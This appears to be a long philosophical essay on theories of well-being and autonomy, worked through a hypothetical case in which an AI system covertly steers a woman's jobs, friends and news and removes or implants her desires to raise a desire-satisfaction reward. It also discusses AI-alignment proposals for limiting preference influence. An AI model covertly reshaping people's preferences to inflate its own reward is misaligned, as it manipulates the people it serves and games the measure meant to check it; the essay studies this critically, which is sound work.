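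Suppose developers build a system whose reward rises when people's desires are satisfied and falls when those desires are frustrated. The system can earn reward by changing the world to fit people's desires or by changing the desires to fit the world. The reward favours neither method, so the system will tend to use whichever earns more. Ruan (2026) warns in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that a system can become highly effective at satisfying wants that it helped to create.

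The earlier scale shows how strong this incentive can be. Nora's other desires total 20, and all of them are satisfied. The scores below cover only the years after the system has finished changing her.

| | Satisfied | Frustrated | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora keeps the wish and the steering continues | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| The system removes the wish | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| The system replaces it with a satisfied desire of intensity 6 | 26 | 0 | 26 |
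| The system replaces it with a satisfied desire of intensity 10 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Lena keeps the wish and no one steers her | 26 | 0 | 26 |

The system could raise Nora's score from 14 to 26 if it stopped steering her. But it could raise her score to 30 if it kept steering her and gave her a passion for something it can easily supply, such as a game it runs. On the actualist theory, which counts the desires people actually have, she would then be better off than Lena.

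The table shows Lena in version one. In version two, her wish has faded too, so she scores 20, the same as Nora after the removal. An actualist therefore treats losing a wish to a system the same as losing it over time. The actualist can still say that the removal left Nora 6 units worse off if she would otherwise have kept the wish and run her own life, though a strong enough replacement cancels that loss.

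In 2024, Micah Carroll and colleagues stated the problem formally by treating people's preferences as part of the world that a system acts on, so that its actions can change them. Most earlier work on AI alignment treated preferences as a fixed target, according to Kanwal and Tran (2026) in *Constructive Alignment*. If preferences can change, someone has to decide which ones to judge the result by. Learning from people's demonstrations favours the preferences they started with, while learning from their later ratings favours the ones they ended up with. What the system did would be bad by Nora's original preferences but good by her final ones.

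Carroll and colleagues also considered a cautious rule, which allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might have. The rule would have protected Nora, because by her original preferences the steered life scores 14 and the life without steering scores 26. However, doing nothing always passes, and Kanwal and Tran expect the rule would often recommend it.

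### How far may a system move someone's preferences?

Kanwal and Tran think that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, so they propose limits on the influence. One of these, "bounded influence", compares the preferences a person can be expected to have under the system's policy with those she would have under some baseline policy:

gap at time t = distance between her expected preferences at t under the system's policy and under the baseline

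The gaps added up over the whole period must stay within a budget, and no single gap may exceed a cap.

Suppose the strength of Nora's wish would stay at 6 under the baseline, but the system lowers it by 1 each year until it is gone. The yearly gaps are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, totaling 21. If the cap is 3 and the budget is 10, the yearly gap exceeds the cap in the fourth year and the running total exceeds the budget in the fifth. The change is too gradual for Nora to notice, but the measure detects it because it compares her with the baseline instead of with herself a year earlier.

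The measure can miss some influence. It compares expected preferences, so a policy equally likely to strengthen Nora's wish by 3 or weaken it by 3 would count as no influence. The result also depends on the baseline. If her wish would have faded at the same rate anyway, as Lena's did in version two, every measured difference is zero even though the system removed the wish. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the distance measure and the limits open. They suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education, and they accept that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate for people whose existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

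A separate limit in the proposal requires that people endorse how things went, judging by the preferences they have at the end. Nora would easily pass this test, because the system shaped the preferences she would judge by. Bounded influence therefore protects her better, but it measures only how far the system moved her, and we need a theory of well-being to determine whether that change was bad for her.

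### Does it matter where a desire came from?

An actualist can accept the scores in the table. Heathwood (2005) defends this position in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, using the example of a man who watches late-night infomercials until he desperately wants a device that cuts hair with a vacuum cleaner. He wants it only because the marketing worked on his sleepless mind. Many people will doubt that getting it does him any good, and Heathwood thinks an actualist can explain much of this doubt.

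Often the man will stop wanting the device once he has it. Heathwood counts a desire as satisfied only if the person still wants the thing when he gets it, so in this case the man doesn't benefit. Or he may like the device but have spent more than he could afford on it. Getting it is then good for him in itself but bad all things considered, because he would have had a better balance of satisfaction over frustration without it. If he stays pleased with the device and can afford it, Heathwood says he is better off. In Heathwood's view, an objectionable origin is not enough to make a desire defective.

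Someone might object that the man doesn't *really* want the device. Heathwood replies that a desire can be "inauthentic" only in the sense that it conflicts with many of the person's other desires. Satisfying it may be bad overall because it frustrates the others. Sumner, who thinks happiness counts for less when it rests on values that aren't a person's own, has a more demanding idea of authenticity.

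Heathwood's explanations work well for ordinary advertising, but they mostly identify problems that a competent AI system could avoid. It could give Nora a new desire that lasts, has few downsides for her and fits well with everything else she wants. An actualist could then object only if her total were lower than it would otherwise have been, and a replacement desire stronger than 6 would remove that objection too.

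The two cases also differ in a way that Heathwood's defence doesn't address. The infomercial gives the man a new desire and leaves his old ones alone, whereas the system takes away a wish that Nora already had. If that wish still counts towards her well-being, so does its removal.

### Wishes that Nora no longer has

Some desire theorists, including Dale Dorsey, hold that a desire can count even after the person has lost it, as Mariqueo-Russell notes in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*. Suppose Nora's lost wish still counts at its full intensity of 6. Removing it leaves her score at 20 − 6 = 14, the same as if she had kept it. With a replacement of intensity 10, her score is 30 − 6 = 24, still below Lena's 26. The system would need a replacement of intensity greater than 12 to make Nora better off than Lena.

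This repair also distinguishes the two women in version two. Lena no longer cares who runs her life, but she still runs it, as she once wanted to. If that earlier wish counts, she scores 26 and Nora scores 14.

The difficulty is that people outgrow many of their wishes. In an example from Richard Brandt, a six-year-old boy wants to spend his fiftieth birthday riding a roller coaster. By the time he is fifty, he no longer wants to, and it is hard to believe that the ride would still be good for him. A defender of past desires can reply that the boy wanted the ride on the assumption that he would still want it at fifty. Nora's wish may not have depended on that assumption. She would probably have been horrified to hear that a system might take the wish away, and perhaps more horrified to hear that she wouldn't miss it.

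But some people hold convictions unconditionally and later have good reason to give them up. Suppose a woman at twenty wants to remain in a religious order whatever she later believes. At forty she loses her faith and leaves. If her old wish counts in full, leaving makes the rest of her life go worse in one respect, even if she is sure she was mistaken. We could discount her wish but not Nora's, because the woman changed her mind for her own reasons. The theory would then depend on how people lose their desires as well as on whether they get what they want.

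Even if only present desires count, Nora may still have suffered a small loss. If she wanted nobody to tamper secretly with what she cares about, the system frustrated that desire while she still had it. But on this view the loss lasts only as long as the desire does, so a system designed to minimize the loss would remove that desire first.

### Giving more weight to lasting desires

A desire theorist might also give more weight to long-standing desires than to passing ones. Mariqueo-Russell points out that if only a desire's strength at the time matters, a driver in a rage can benefit more from shouting at another motorist than from finishing a book he has wanted to write for years. On his alternative, the value of satisfying a desire increases with how long the person has it and with its average strength over that time. He suggests multiplying the two, with each additional year adding less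 than the one before.

Averaging a wish's strength over time helps when a system gradually weakens the wish. Suppose the strength of Nora's wish falls steadily from 9 to 3 while the system steers her. At the end, her frustration counts as 3 if we use only the wish's present strength, but as 6 if we use the average. With averaging, the harm therefore falls more slowly than the strength of the wish. Once the wish is gone, however, theult depends on whether lost desires count, which Mariqueo-Russell leaves open.

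The extra weight for duration protects people from implanted desires that don't last. Suppose the first ten years of a desire count in full, the next twenty count half, and later years add nothing. A satisfied wish with an average strength of 6 that lasts thirty years is then worth 6 × (10 + 10) = 120. An implanted craving of strength 10 is worth only 20 if it fades after two years, but 200 if the system can make it last thirty.

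The theory also implies that people can benefit more from satisfying some desires if they have to wait. Someone who wants to climb Everest before she dies may benefit more from doing it late, once the ambition has become part of who she is. Mariqueo-Russell accepts this implication when the waiting is not itself frustrating. A system designed to maximize well-being as the theory measures it might therefore implant desires early and satisfy them late.

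This approach is appealing partly because people tend to identify with their long-standing desires and feel alienated from many passing ones. But a desire's duration is only a rough sign of whether it is the person's own, and an AI that steers someone over a long time can produce lasting desires too.

### What Nora would want if she knew

Informed-desire theorists count the desires a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without error. They usually motivate this view with cases like Heathwood's thirsty man, who wants to drink from a river without knowing it is polluted. Heathwood thinks a theory that counts actual desires can also explain why the drink is bad for him overall, because the illness would frustrate so many of his other desires. Steering has no such after-effects for Nora, so if it is bad for her on an informed-desire theory, the reason must be that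 she would want something different if she knew about it.

Whether she would depends on her psychology. Assuming that the system has removed the wish without replacing it, and that information would revive the wish at its old intensity or not at all, there are at least three possibilities.

| Effect of full information | Lena, version two | Nora, version two |
|---|---|---|
| The wish doesn't return | 20 | 20 |
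| Understanding what independence is like revives the wish in both women | 26 | 14 |
| Only learning of the removal revives the wish | 20 | 14 |

We described Nora in version two as someone who would not mind if her choices were not her own, so the first row seems to fit her, at least if she learned only about the steering. It would be a greater shock to learn that she used to care and that a system had secretly stopped her from caring. She might then want to care again, much as someone might turn against a taste after discovering that a hypnotist had given it to him. Lena has nothing like this to discover, so her informed desires stay as they are.

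An informed-desire theory can therefore imply a loss where actualist theories don't, but it won't always. The system could make Nora so indifferent that learning any fact, including that the system had caused her indifference, wouldn't change it. The theory would then imply a loss only for people whose steering was incomplete.

Information can also change what people want without correcting a mistake. If Nora learned everything her friends had ever thought about her, she might become too despondent to want much at all, and her remaining desires would be a poor guide to what is good for her. Peter Railton's version of the theory reduces this problem by asking what a fully informed person would want her actual, less informed self to want. But a fully informed Nora might decide that, as long as the steering continues, her actual self is better off without a wish that the system would only frustrate.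 She would then approve of the wish's removal, though she might still wish that the steering had never begun.

### Adaptive preferences

Perhaps a desire theorist should exclude adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to limited or arranged circumstances. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox no longer has a frustrated desire, but only because he has stopped wanting the grapes. Amartya Sen similarly argued that people in lifelong poverty may learn to want very little, so a measure based on their desires will understate their deprivation. Martha Nussbaum described women in rural India who apparently felt no anger about lacking a reliable supply of clean water until a government programme encouraged them to question their situation.

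Like these people, Nora no longer wants something she can't have. But the people Sen and Nussbaum describe are often hungry, ill or exhausted, so hedonists and actualists can also explain why their lives go badly. Nora has no such hardships, so someone can be certain that the women without clean water are badly off and still doubt that she is.

Excluding adaptive preferences also doesn't account for the wish she lost. If we exclude the implanted desire of intensity 10, her score does fall from 30 to 20, below the 26 she would have had if she had kept her wish and run her own life. But to count the removal of her wish as a continuing frustration, we would have to include a desire she no longer has, either because she once had it or because she would have it under better conditions. We have already considered both of those repairs.

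The exclusion would also be too broad. Suppose an injury ends a footballer's career and he comes to love coaching. He has adjusted his desires to his circumstances, but his success as a coach surely makes his life better. Heathwood makes a similar point about someone who will never be able to afford concert tickets or fine dining. That person is probably better off keeping a taste for piped music and mashed potatoes than acquiring expensive tastes he can't satisfy.

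So a theorist needs a way to separate harmful adaptation from sensible adjustment. They could ask whether the person has given up something worth having. Sen and Nussbaum both took a similar approach, judging people's lives partly by what they are able to do and be. Or the theorist could ask how the preference arose. Either test could count Nora as worse off than the footballer, but neither fits the original idea that people are well off to the extent that they get what they want.

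### Good for the later Nora, bad for the earlier one

Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from one standpoint in time and bad from another. She focuses on transformative experiences, which change what people care about, as becoming a parent often does. After such an experience has given someone an adaptive preference, getting what she now wants can be better for her than getting what she would have wanted if a different experience had changed her. But from the standpoint of her earlier self, a different transformation may still have been better. Terlazzo defends both claims across the most widely held accounts of well-being.

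This fits Nora well. Once the system has replaced her wish to run her own life with a desire of intensity 10, ending the steering would satisfy no desire she still has, and she would lose a great deal if it also took away what she now loves. From the standpoint of her youth, she would have been better off growing into someone who kept that wish and fulfilled it, or whose interests changed in some less restrictive way. So we can think the system harmed her without thinking that undoing the change late in her life would benefit her. But this view doesn't include a way to combine the two standpoints into a judgment of how well her life went as a whole.

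One way would be to take the highest total, but that makes Nora's desires replaceable. If only the total matters, she seems to have as much reason to swap a desire for one that is easier to satisfy as to get what she already wants. Dorsey discusses this problem for theories that base a person's good on her preferences. Richard Arneson imagines being happily married and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking, then being offered a pill that would replace these attachments with a desire for things like television and mindless work. The pill would give him more satisfaction over his lifetime, but it is far from obvious that taking it would be best for him.

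*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, an online essay, changes the example so that the pill makes Arneson want only to learn more about the world. Taking it still seems questionable, so the worry isn't just that television is a poor substitute for philosophy. The essay proposes that it is good for people to have their preferences satisfied, but that creating a new preference and satisfying it is not in itself a benefit. On this view, satisfying the implanted desire adds nothing to Nora's score, and her original wish still counts against the steering. She scores 14 however strong the implanted desire is, so the system can no longer compensate her by giving her something else to want.

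That is the result many people will want for Nora, but the same rule has odd implications in other cases. Suppose a girl takes up the violin at school and loves it for the rest of her life. If satisfying a newly created desire doesn't benefit her, then satisfying her desire to play doesn't in itself make her better off than if she had never picked up a violin. A compromise could count the satisfaction of new desires, but give it less weight than the satisfaction of existing ones. The system could then compensate Nora, though it would need to give her a stronger replacement desire.

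### Ordinary upbringing

The violin example raises a more general problem for anyone who objects to the system. If a desire stopped counting whenever someone had secretly influenced it, very little satisfaction would count toward anyone's well-being, because parents and teachers shape children's desires all the time, often on purpose and without telling them. Parents who praise a child's curiosity and ignore her tantrums influence what she will want as an adult. Lena's wish to run her own life probably began with influences like these. Kanwal and Tran note that schools, democratic institutions and public health campaigns also try to shape what people want, and that much of this is widely accepted.

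One reply is that parents usually want what is best for their child, whereas the system is built to get a high score. The difference matters when we judge what each does, and good intentions may make good results more likely. But it doesn't show that the resulting desires differ in value for the people who have them. A loving father can push his daughter into an ambition that makes her miserable, and a father who wants a prodigy to show off can give his child a lasting love of music.

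Openness seems more relevant. A child can usually work out later how her parents influenced her, and can then argue with them or rebel. Nora never gets that chance. This difference matters on historical accounts of autonomy, but it is harder for a desire theorist to use. If a woman's parents died before she could question them, and she would have kept the same desires anyway, it is hard to see why satisfying those desires should be worth less to her.

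The best reply for a desire theorist is that Nora already had a strong wish about who should run her life, and the system removed it without her agreement. Parents who teach a baby to value independence don't override such a wish, because the baby doesn't have one yet. The same distinction explains why drugging an adult into a new faith seems worse for him than raising a child in it, even if both end up equally devout. Education sometimes goes against what a child wants, as when a teacher wins over a boy who hates reading. But the boy's dislike is usually weak and poorly informed, and reading helps him get many other things he wants.

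This reply requires counting wishes that people have lost, which raises the problems we have already seen. It also fails if the system starts early enough. Suppose the system influences a girl called Mira from infancy so that she never wants to run her own life. It gives her a desire of intensity 10 instead and satisfies it for as long as she lives. She never had an earlier wish for the system to frustrate, and she scores 30 on the actualist scale. By this standard, the system harms people least when it shapes them most completely. Anyone who thinks Mira is still missing something must hold either that running her own life would be good for her even though she never wants to, or that satisfying a desire is worth less when a system implanted it.

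## Does satisfaction count if it is uninformed or was implanted?

Mira gets everything she wants, but only because a system decided what she would want. A hybrid theorist can say that her satisfaction counts in full only if it meets a further condition, and so can object to her situation without claiming that she needs something she has no interest in.

### Authentic happiness

In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), L. W. Sumner argued that well-being is authentic happiness. By happiness he meant endorsing the conditions of your life, or experiencing them as satisfying. Happiness is authentic if it is informed and autonomous.

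Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, explains the two conditions. A person is well enough informed if nothing else she could learn would change how she evaluates her life. This applies only to the parts of her life that clearly matter to her, so she can be wrong about the height of Everest and still be authentically happy. The autonomy condition concerns the standards she uses to judge her life. Sumner was thinking of people with adaptive preferences, such as a beggar without hope or a housewife whose husband dominates her. He objected that they had never had the chance to form their own values, not that their values were objectively mistaken.

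Suppose in version one, Nora would lower her rating from 8 to 5 if she learned about the steering. Lena would learn only that nobody steers her, so she would stay at 8. Nora's happiness is therefore not fully informed, and her 8 overstates her well-being. Her standards are mostly her own, though, because the system chose her jobs, friends and news but did not change her wish to run her own life.

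In version two, she wouldn't mind learning that a system had arranged her options, so her rating would stay at 8. (Learning that the system had also removed her old wish might upset her, but suppose it wouldn't.) The problem now is that the system changed the standards she judges her life by, so she no longer cares who runs it.

There could also be a third Nora, who never cared who arranged her options and whose indifference owes nothing to the system.

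| | Would the truth lower her rating? | Did a system shape her standards? | Authentically happy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora, version one | Yes | No | No |
| Nora, version two | No | Yes | No |
| Nora, never cared | No | No | Yes |
| Lena, either version | No | No | Yes |

Sumner's theory therefore implies a loss in both versions, for different reasons, but no loss for the Nora who never cared. Sumner intends that last result. *A Critique of Sumner's Account of Welfare* (2010) quotes him rejecting a stricter condition because it "presumes to dictate to individuals" how much their own ignorance should matter to them.

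Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, argues that a theory built on people's own attitudes can still discount attitudes that rest on deception. People's attitudes are often about the world and not only about how it seems to them, as their anger on discovering a deception suggests. He quotes James Griffin, who would want to remain his own master even if a "personal despot" could give him better experiences, at least if they weren't much better. On Sumner's view, a theory that ignored the deception would override what people like Griffin care about.

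This is a good answer for Nora in version one, because she too wants to be her own master. It doesn't justify discounting her satisfaction in version two, because she no longer wants this.

### How much information is enough?

Sumner thinks a deceived person's own verdict, once he knows the truth, determines how well his life was going. A businessman who learns that his family never loved him might decide that his life was a farce or that it was great anyway, and Sumner would accept either verdict.

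Petersen points out that people can change such verdicts without learning anything new. Suppose someone tells Nora the truth when she is sixty. She is furious and rates her earlier life 4. By seventy she has mellowed and rates the same years 7. Both verdicts are informed, and if both are autonomous, the theory doesn't determine which is right. In our original case she never finds out, so we would have to choose when, in an imaginary future, to ask her.

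This is a problem if we want an exact figure, but it matters less for the comparison with Lena. Both of Nora's informed ratings are below 8, so she is worse off than Lena whichever we use. The theory doesn't determine whether she has lost a little or a lot.

Petersen also imagines a businessman who would rather not be told, because the truth might spoil his pleasant life. He expects people to be more reluctant to deny that this man is doing well. But someone who doesn't want to know may still mind. A person might refuse the result of a genetic test because the disease would matter so much to her. If Nora would rather not hear about any steering because it would upset her, that is evidence that she would not stay satisfied if she learned the truth.

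He also complains that, on this theory, none of us could be sure that our lives contain any well-being right now. Lena, for example, can't rule out that what happened to Nora has also happened to her. But any theory on which hidden facts matter has some implication like this, and it is no more troubling than being unable to prove that your friends like you.

Petersen's hospital example is a stronger objection to the claim that well-being has to be authentic. You have time to visit only one of two dying acquaintances. The first would be delighted because he wrongly thinks you like him, but he would see no value in the visit if he knew the truth. The second knows that you are only easing your conscience, and would enjoy the visit a little. If authenticity is strictly necessary for well-being, visiting the first man does him no good. Petersen uses this to argue about what you should do, but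 it is also hard to believe as a claim about the man's well-being. It would be easier to accept that his delight counts for less than it would if you did like him. Petersen notes that Sumner mentions this possibility, though adopting it means giving up the claim that well-being has to be authentic.

### Pleasure in things that aren't so

Fred Feldman's truth-adjusted hedonism applies a discount of this kind to pleasures that are about something, such as being pleased that your daughter has found work. On this theory, such a pleasure is worth more if what the person is pleased about is true.

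Suppose that in one year, Nora gets 20 units of pleasure from things that are true, such as her friends' affection, and 6 from the thought that she runs her own life. Feldman's idea doesn't require any particular discount, so let us count false pleasures at a tenth of their size:

Nora: 20 + (0.1 × 6) = 20.6

Lena: 20 + 6 = 26

If false pleasures counted at half their size, Nora would score 23. Her score also depends on exactly what pleases her. Suppose 4 of the 20 units counted as true pleasure are pleasure in having found her job without anyone's help. That pleasure is false too, so she would have 16 units of true pleasure and 10 of false pleasure. With false pleasures counted at a tenth of their size, she would then score 17.

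The theory implies no loss in version two. Neither woman still cares who runs her life, so neither takes pleasure in the thought of running it, and each scores 20. If the system then gives Nora a passion for a game that brings her 10 units of pleasure, she scores 30, because she really does play the game and win. The discount applies to pleasure that depends on misinformation, but not to pleasure that comes from tastes the system has changed.

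Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, still counts this theory as hedonism. Feldman develops such theories in *Pleasure and the Good Life*, but the book's reviewer thinks hedonism loses the idea that first made it attractive once other standards can adjust the value of a pleasure. Whether or not the theory counts as hedonism, Crisp's and Bramble's defences of hedonism can't support it, because it gives up the experience requirement.

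Pallies's own theory explains Nora's loss without discounting her pleasure. On his view, if someone is disposed to take pleasure in something, that thing is good for her, as well as the pleasure. His example is a novice violinist who would love to have the audience's attention but is too absorbed in playing to notice whether she has it. He thinks it is very good for her if people are listening. By the same reasoning, Nora's pleasure in version one counts in full, but Lena has a further good because she really runs her own life.

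Theories that discount false happiness have particular trouble with suffering. Petersen describes a man who points a toy gun at you, says he will shoot after counting to ten, and then walks away. If you had known the gun was a toy, you would have run off and felt much less afraid. Your terror was uninformed, so Sumner's information condition seems to imply that it was not bad for you at the time. If we applied Feldman's discount to pains too, 50 units of terror would count as 5.

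Neither result is believable. A theorist could apply the conditions only to happiness and count all suffering in full. That gives the right answer about the gun, but the theorist must then explain why falsehood makes joy less valuable without making fear less bad. One possible reason is that joy is partly an endorsement of how things are, which can be mistaken, while terror is awful whatever it is about. A hedonist will reply that joy is also wonderful whatever it is about.

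### Satisfaction with life as a whole

Without its two conditions, Sumner's theory would be a simple life-satisfaction theory, on which a person's well-being is her own judgement of how her life is going overall. Plant writes in *Life satisfaction and its discontents* that this view is popular among social scientists but has had little attention from philosophers. It appeals because it lets people decide what makes their own lives go well. Plant gives the example of a poor and miserable painter who firmly believes that her life is going better than it would if she were a happy accountant. A hedonist has to say that she is wrong, because she would be happier as an accountant.

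On the simple version, Nora's rating of 8 is correct by definition, as long as she means it. *The Elements of Well-Being* raises the worry that someone can feel satisfied with his life while being deluded about nearly everything except whether he feels satisfied.

Plant argues that life-satisfaction theories are a kind of desire theory, the one that counts only what Parfit calls global desires, which are desires about one's life as a whole. Plant asks how anyone could judge her life as a whole except by comparing it with how she wants it to go. Parfit argued for counting only global desires by imagining a drug that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant to take but leaves people with a strong desire for another dose every morning. If every desire counts, people with a lifetime's supply benefit each day from satisfying the craving. They needn't benefit if only global desires count, because few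 people want a life like that.

The obvious objection, which Plant takes from Haybron, is that satisfying a desire means actually getting what you want, while being satisfied with your life only means thinking you have it. Plant replies that desire theories and life-satisfaction theories can each take either form. Heathwood's subjective desire theory counts what people believe they have, and Sumner's life-satisfaction theory takes account of the facts.

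This reply is correct but incomplete. What a theory implies about Nora does depend less on its name than on whether it takes account of the facts, but two theories that do so can still disagree. Suppose Nora strongly wants to run her own life, learns that she hasn't, and decides that her life was great anyway. Sumner accepts her judgment, but a global desire theorist who counts the desire she had at the time will say that it went unfulfilled. Plant could answer that her reaction shows the desire was never strong. That may be true of some people, but others will have had a strong desire and later changed their minds.

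Plant also objects to letting people's own judgement settle how well their lives are going. If your life is going as well as you judge it to be, you can make it go perfectly by deciding that it is perfect, and your reason could be that Paris is the capital of France. Sumner's conditions wouldn't prevent this, because you could be well informed about Paris and decide without being manipulated. Governments could also stop trying to make people richer or healthier and just encourage them to rate their lives more highly.

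A defender of Sumner can reply that people can't simply decide to be satisfied. On his theory, happiness includes experiencing your life as satisfying, and calling your life a 10 doesn't produce that experience. Still, some people might talk themselves into feeling satisfied, and a persuasive AI system might make that much easier. If the system did this openly and with good arguments, the autonomy condition doesn't seem to rule out the resulting satisfaction.

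### Enjoying what is worthwhile

Parfit's closing suggestion, which Kagan has also explored, is that a person's enjoyment counts toward her well-being only if what she enjoys is worthwhile, and that how she came to enjoy it doesn't matter.

Suppose that each enjoyment counts in proportion to the worth of its object, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nora gets 20 units of pleasure from real things: 10 from her friends, who have a worth of 1, and 10 from her job, which has a worth of 0.8. Running one's own life also has a worth of 1. In version one, Lena scores 10 + 8 + 6 = 24. Nora scores only 18, because her other 6 units of pleasure come from an independence that doesn't exist.

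In version two, they both score 18. Lena still runs her own life but no longer enjoys doing so, and on this theory a good that nobody enjoys adds nothing.

The theory gives some protection against implanted tastes. If the system's game has a worth of only 0.2, then 10 units of pleasure in it add 2 to Nora's score, which rises to 20. On a theory that counted every pleasure in full, they would add 10. But the system could have given her a passion for the violin instead. If playing it has a worth of 0.9, the same 10 units would raise her score to 27, higher than Lena's in version one. A theorist who thinks there is something wrong with implanting even a love of music needs to add a condition on where the taste came from.

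The verdict on version one also depends on treating independence as worthwhile. If its worth were 0, the two women would score 18 each.

### Whose standards are they?

Theories of enjoying the good explicitly assume that some things are worthwhile whether or not people think so. Sumner wanted to avoid this assumption. His information condition avoids it because it appeals only to what the person herself would say, but it is less clear that his autonomy condition does.

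*Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* presents the difficulty as one for any theory based on people's attitudes. Such a theory must separate flawed attitudes from sound ones, which is hard to do while leaving the final authority with the person who holds them. Sumner's critics disagree about how subjective his theory is. Bognar (2010) argues in *Authentic Happiness* that Sumner's conditions lead to an extreme form of subjectivism, while Badhwar argues in *Happiness* that authenticity works as an objective standard.

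Each criticism fits one of his conditions. Nora's own reactions decide whether she is well enough informed, so a system could make her meet that condition by making her indifferent to what she doesn't know. In version two, the theory discounts her satisfaction even though she doesn't object to how her standards arose, because her reactions don't decide whether she is autonomous.

Sumner could reply that this doesn't make autonomy a further good. A court throws out a forged will because it doesn't express what the dead person wanted, and the court can do this without thinking that genuine signatures are valuable in themselves. Similarly, if the system set Nora's standards, her satisfaction reflects what the system was steering her to think rather than her own view.

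The comparison works fairly well for Nora, who had her own standards before the system interfered, but badly for Mira, who had no earlier views for it to replace. If we set Mira's satisfaction aside, we have nothing else of hers to judge her life by. The problem of ordinary upbringing also returns, because Sumner didn't give a full account of autonomy that would distinguish Mira from a child whose parents quietly encouraged her to love books.

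Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, proposes that preferences are authentic if and only if they have no covert explanation. If an explanation is covert whenever the person doesn't know about it, most of Lena's preferences will fail the test, since few people know where their tastes came from. A more plausible test would exclude only influences that would stop working if the person knew about them. Most people who love books would still love them after learning that their parents had planned it, so their preference would pass. But Mira might also still love her game after learning how she came to love it, and a competent system would try to make sure that she did.

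Sumner applies the two conditions only to those with the mental capacities to meet them, so the happiness of animals and small children counts without meeting them. If authenticity is strictly necessary for adults, then Mira's delight in the game makes her life better when she is three but not when she is thirty. This would mean that a woman who has been happy for decades has had no well-being since childhood, which is very hard to believe.

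So the theorist should say that Mira's satisfaction counts for something, but for less than it would if her standards were her own. She wouldn't change her mind if she knew the truth, she takes pleasure in real things, and we can suppose that those things are worthwhile. The most natural remaining explanation of why her satisfaction counts for less is that she lacks autonomy, and that autonomy is good for her whether or not she wants it.

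## Is autonomy good in itself, and does hidden steering remove it?

A lack of autonomy can explain what Mira is missing only if hidden steering takes autonomy away and autonomy is good for people apart from what it brings them. Philosophers dispute both claims. Their usual examples of threats to autonomy are brainwashing and addiction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), but they disagree about what makes them threats. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* points out that autonomy can't require people to create their desires from nothing, because then nobody would have it. So we need an account that distinguishes what the system does to Nora from the ordinary influences that also formed Lena.

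### Endorsing your own desires

Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are about our other desires. On his early account, a person governs herself when she wants to be moved by the desire that moves her. An addict who hates his craving fails this test, but a willing addict passes. Frankfurt meant this as an account of free will, and other philosophers adopted it as an account of autonomy.

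Nora passes Frankfurt's test in version one because she wants the job she takes and is glad that she wants that kind of work. Frankfurt looks only at how her desires relate to each other, so for him it doesn't matter that a system chose the vacancies. She also passes in version two, because she doesn't mind being indifferent about who runs her life.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sets out the usual objection that manipulation can shape second-order desires too. In version two, the system could have produced both Nora's indifference and her contentment with it. Checking her second-order desires against third-order ones wouldn't help, since the system could have shaped those as well. Anyone who thinks thorough brainwashing destroys autonomy needs a stricter account than Frankfurt's.

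### How the desires arose

John Christman's account also considers how a desire developed. In *History and Personal Autonomy*, Mele (1993) quotes Christman's original version, on which a person is autonomous relative to a desire if she didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted it if she had paid attention to it. Her lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

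In version one, Nora came to want her job because the system showed her three vacancies to make her want it. If she had seen this happening, she would probably have resisted, so she is not autonomous relative to that desire. But people can dislike how they came to want something and still be glad they want it. Christman himself noticed that someone might love playing the piano and hate the way she learned.

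His 2009 version, quoted in *Autonomous by default* (Quante 2012), avoids this problem. It concerns a person's basic values and commitments, and requires that she would not feel alienated from them if she reflected on how they arose. Nora might be appalled to learn how she met her friends but still want to keep them. If so, she is autonomous relative to those friendships. She is also autonomous relative to her wish to run her own life, which the system never touched.

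In version two, the result depends on how Nora would react if she learned that the system had removed this wish. If she would feel that her indifference wasn't really hers, she is not autonomous in this respect. If she wouldn't mind, she lacks autonomy only if something distorted her reflection. A system that dulled her ability to think about the subject would have distorted it, but one that changed her values and left her reasoning intact might not have. Quante identifies a further weakness, which is that Christman seems to rule out only *deep* alienation, the kind that leaves a person unable to present a settled sense of herself to others. If Nora would regret the change but carry on much as before, she would still count as autonomous.

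### Independence from other people

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz describes autonomous people as part authors of their own lives. They need the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence, which means that nobody coerces or manipulates them.

Nora has the mental abilities that autonomy requires. She saw only three jobs when dozens would have suited her, but Lena also saw only three, so if that range is adequate for Lena, it is adequate for Nora. Any difference in their autonomy must come from independence.

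Nobody coerces Nora, and whether the system manipulates her depends on how it steers her. Raz says that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone but distorts how she makes decisions or forms preferences. Removing Nora's wish in version two fits this description well. Arranging which vacancies she sees doesn't, because she compares the three jobs sensibly. But Raz objects to coercion and manipulation because they subject one person's will to another's, and a system that chooses three vacancies to get Nora to take one of them does something very similar. Counting this as manipulation too would be in the spirit of his account.

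Picking true news reports is another borderline case. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) questions what he takes to be the dominant view, that manipulators intentionally bypass or subvert a person's rational capacities. Nora reads accurate reports and draws reasonable conclusions, so on that view it's hard to say that the system manipulates her. Yet it chose the reports for their effect on her vote, not because they were what she most needed to know. A barrister also selects evidence for its effect on a jury, but the jurors know whose side the barrister is on and hear from the other side.

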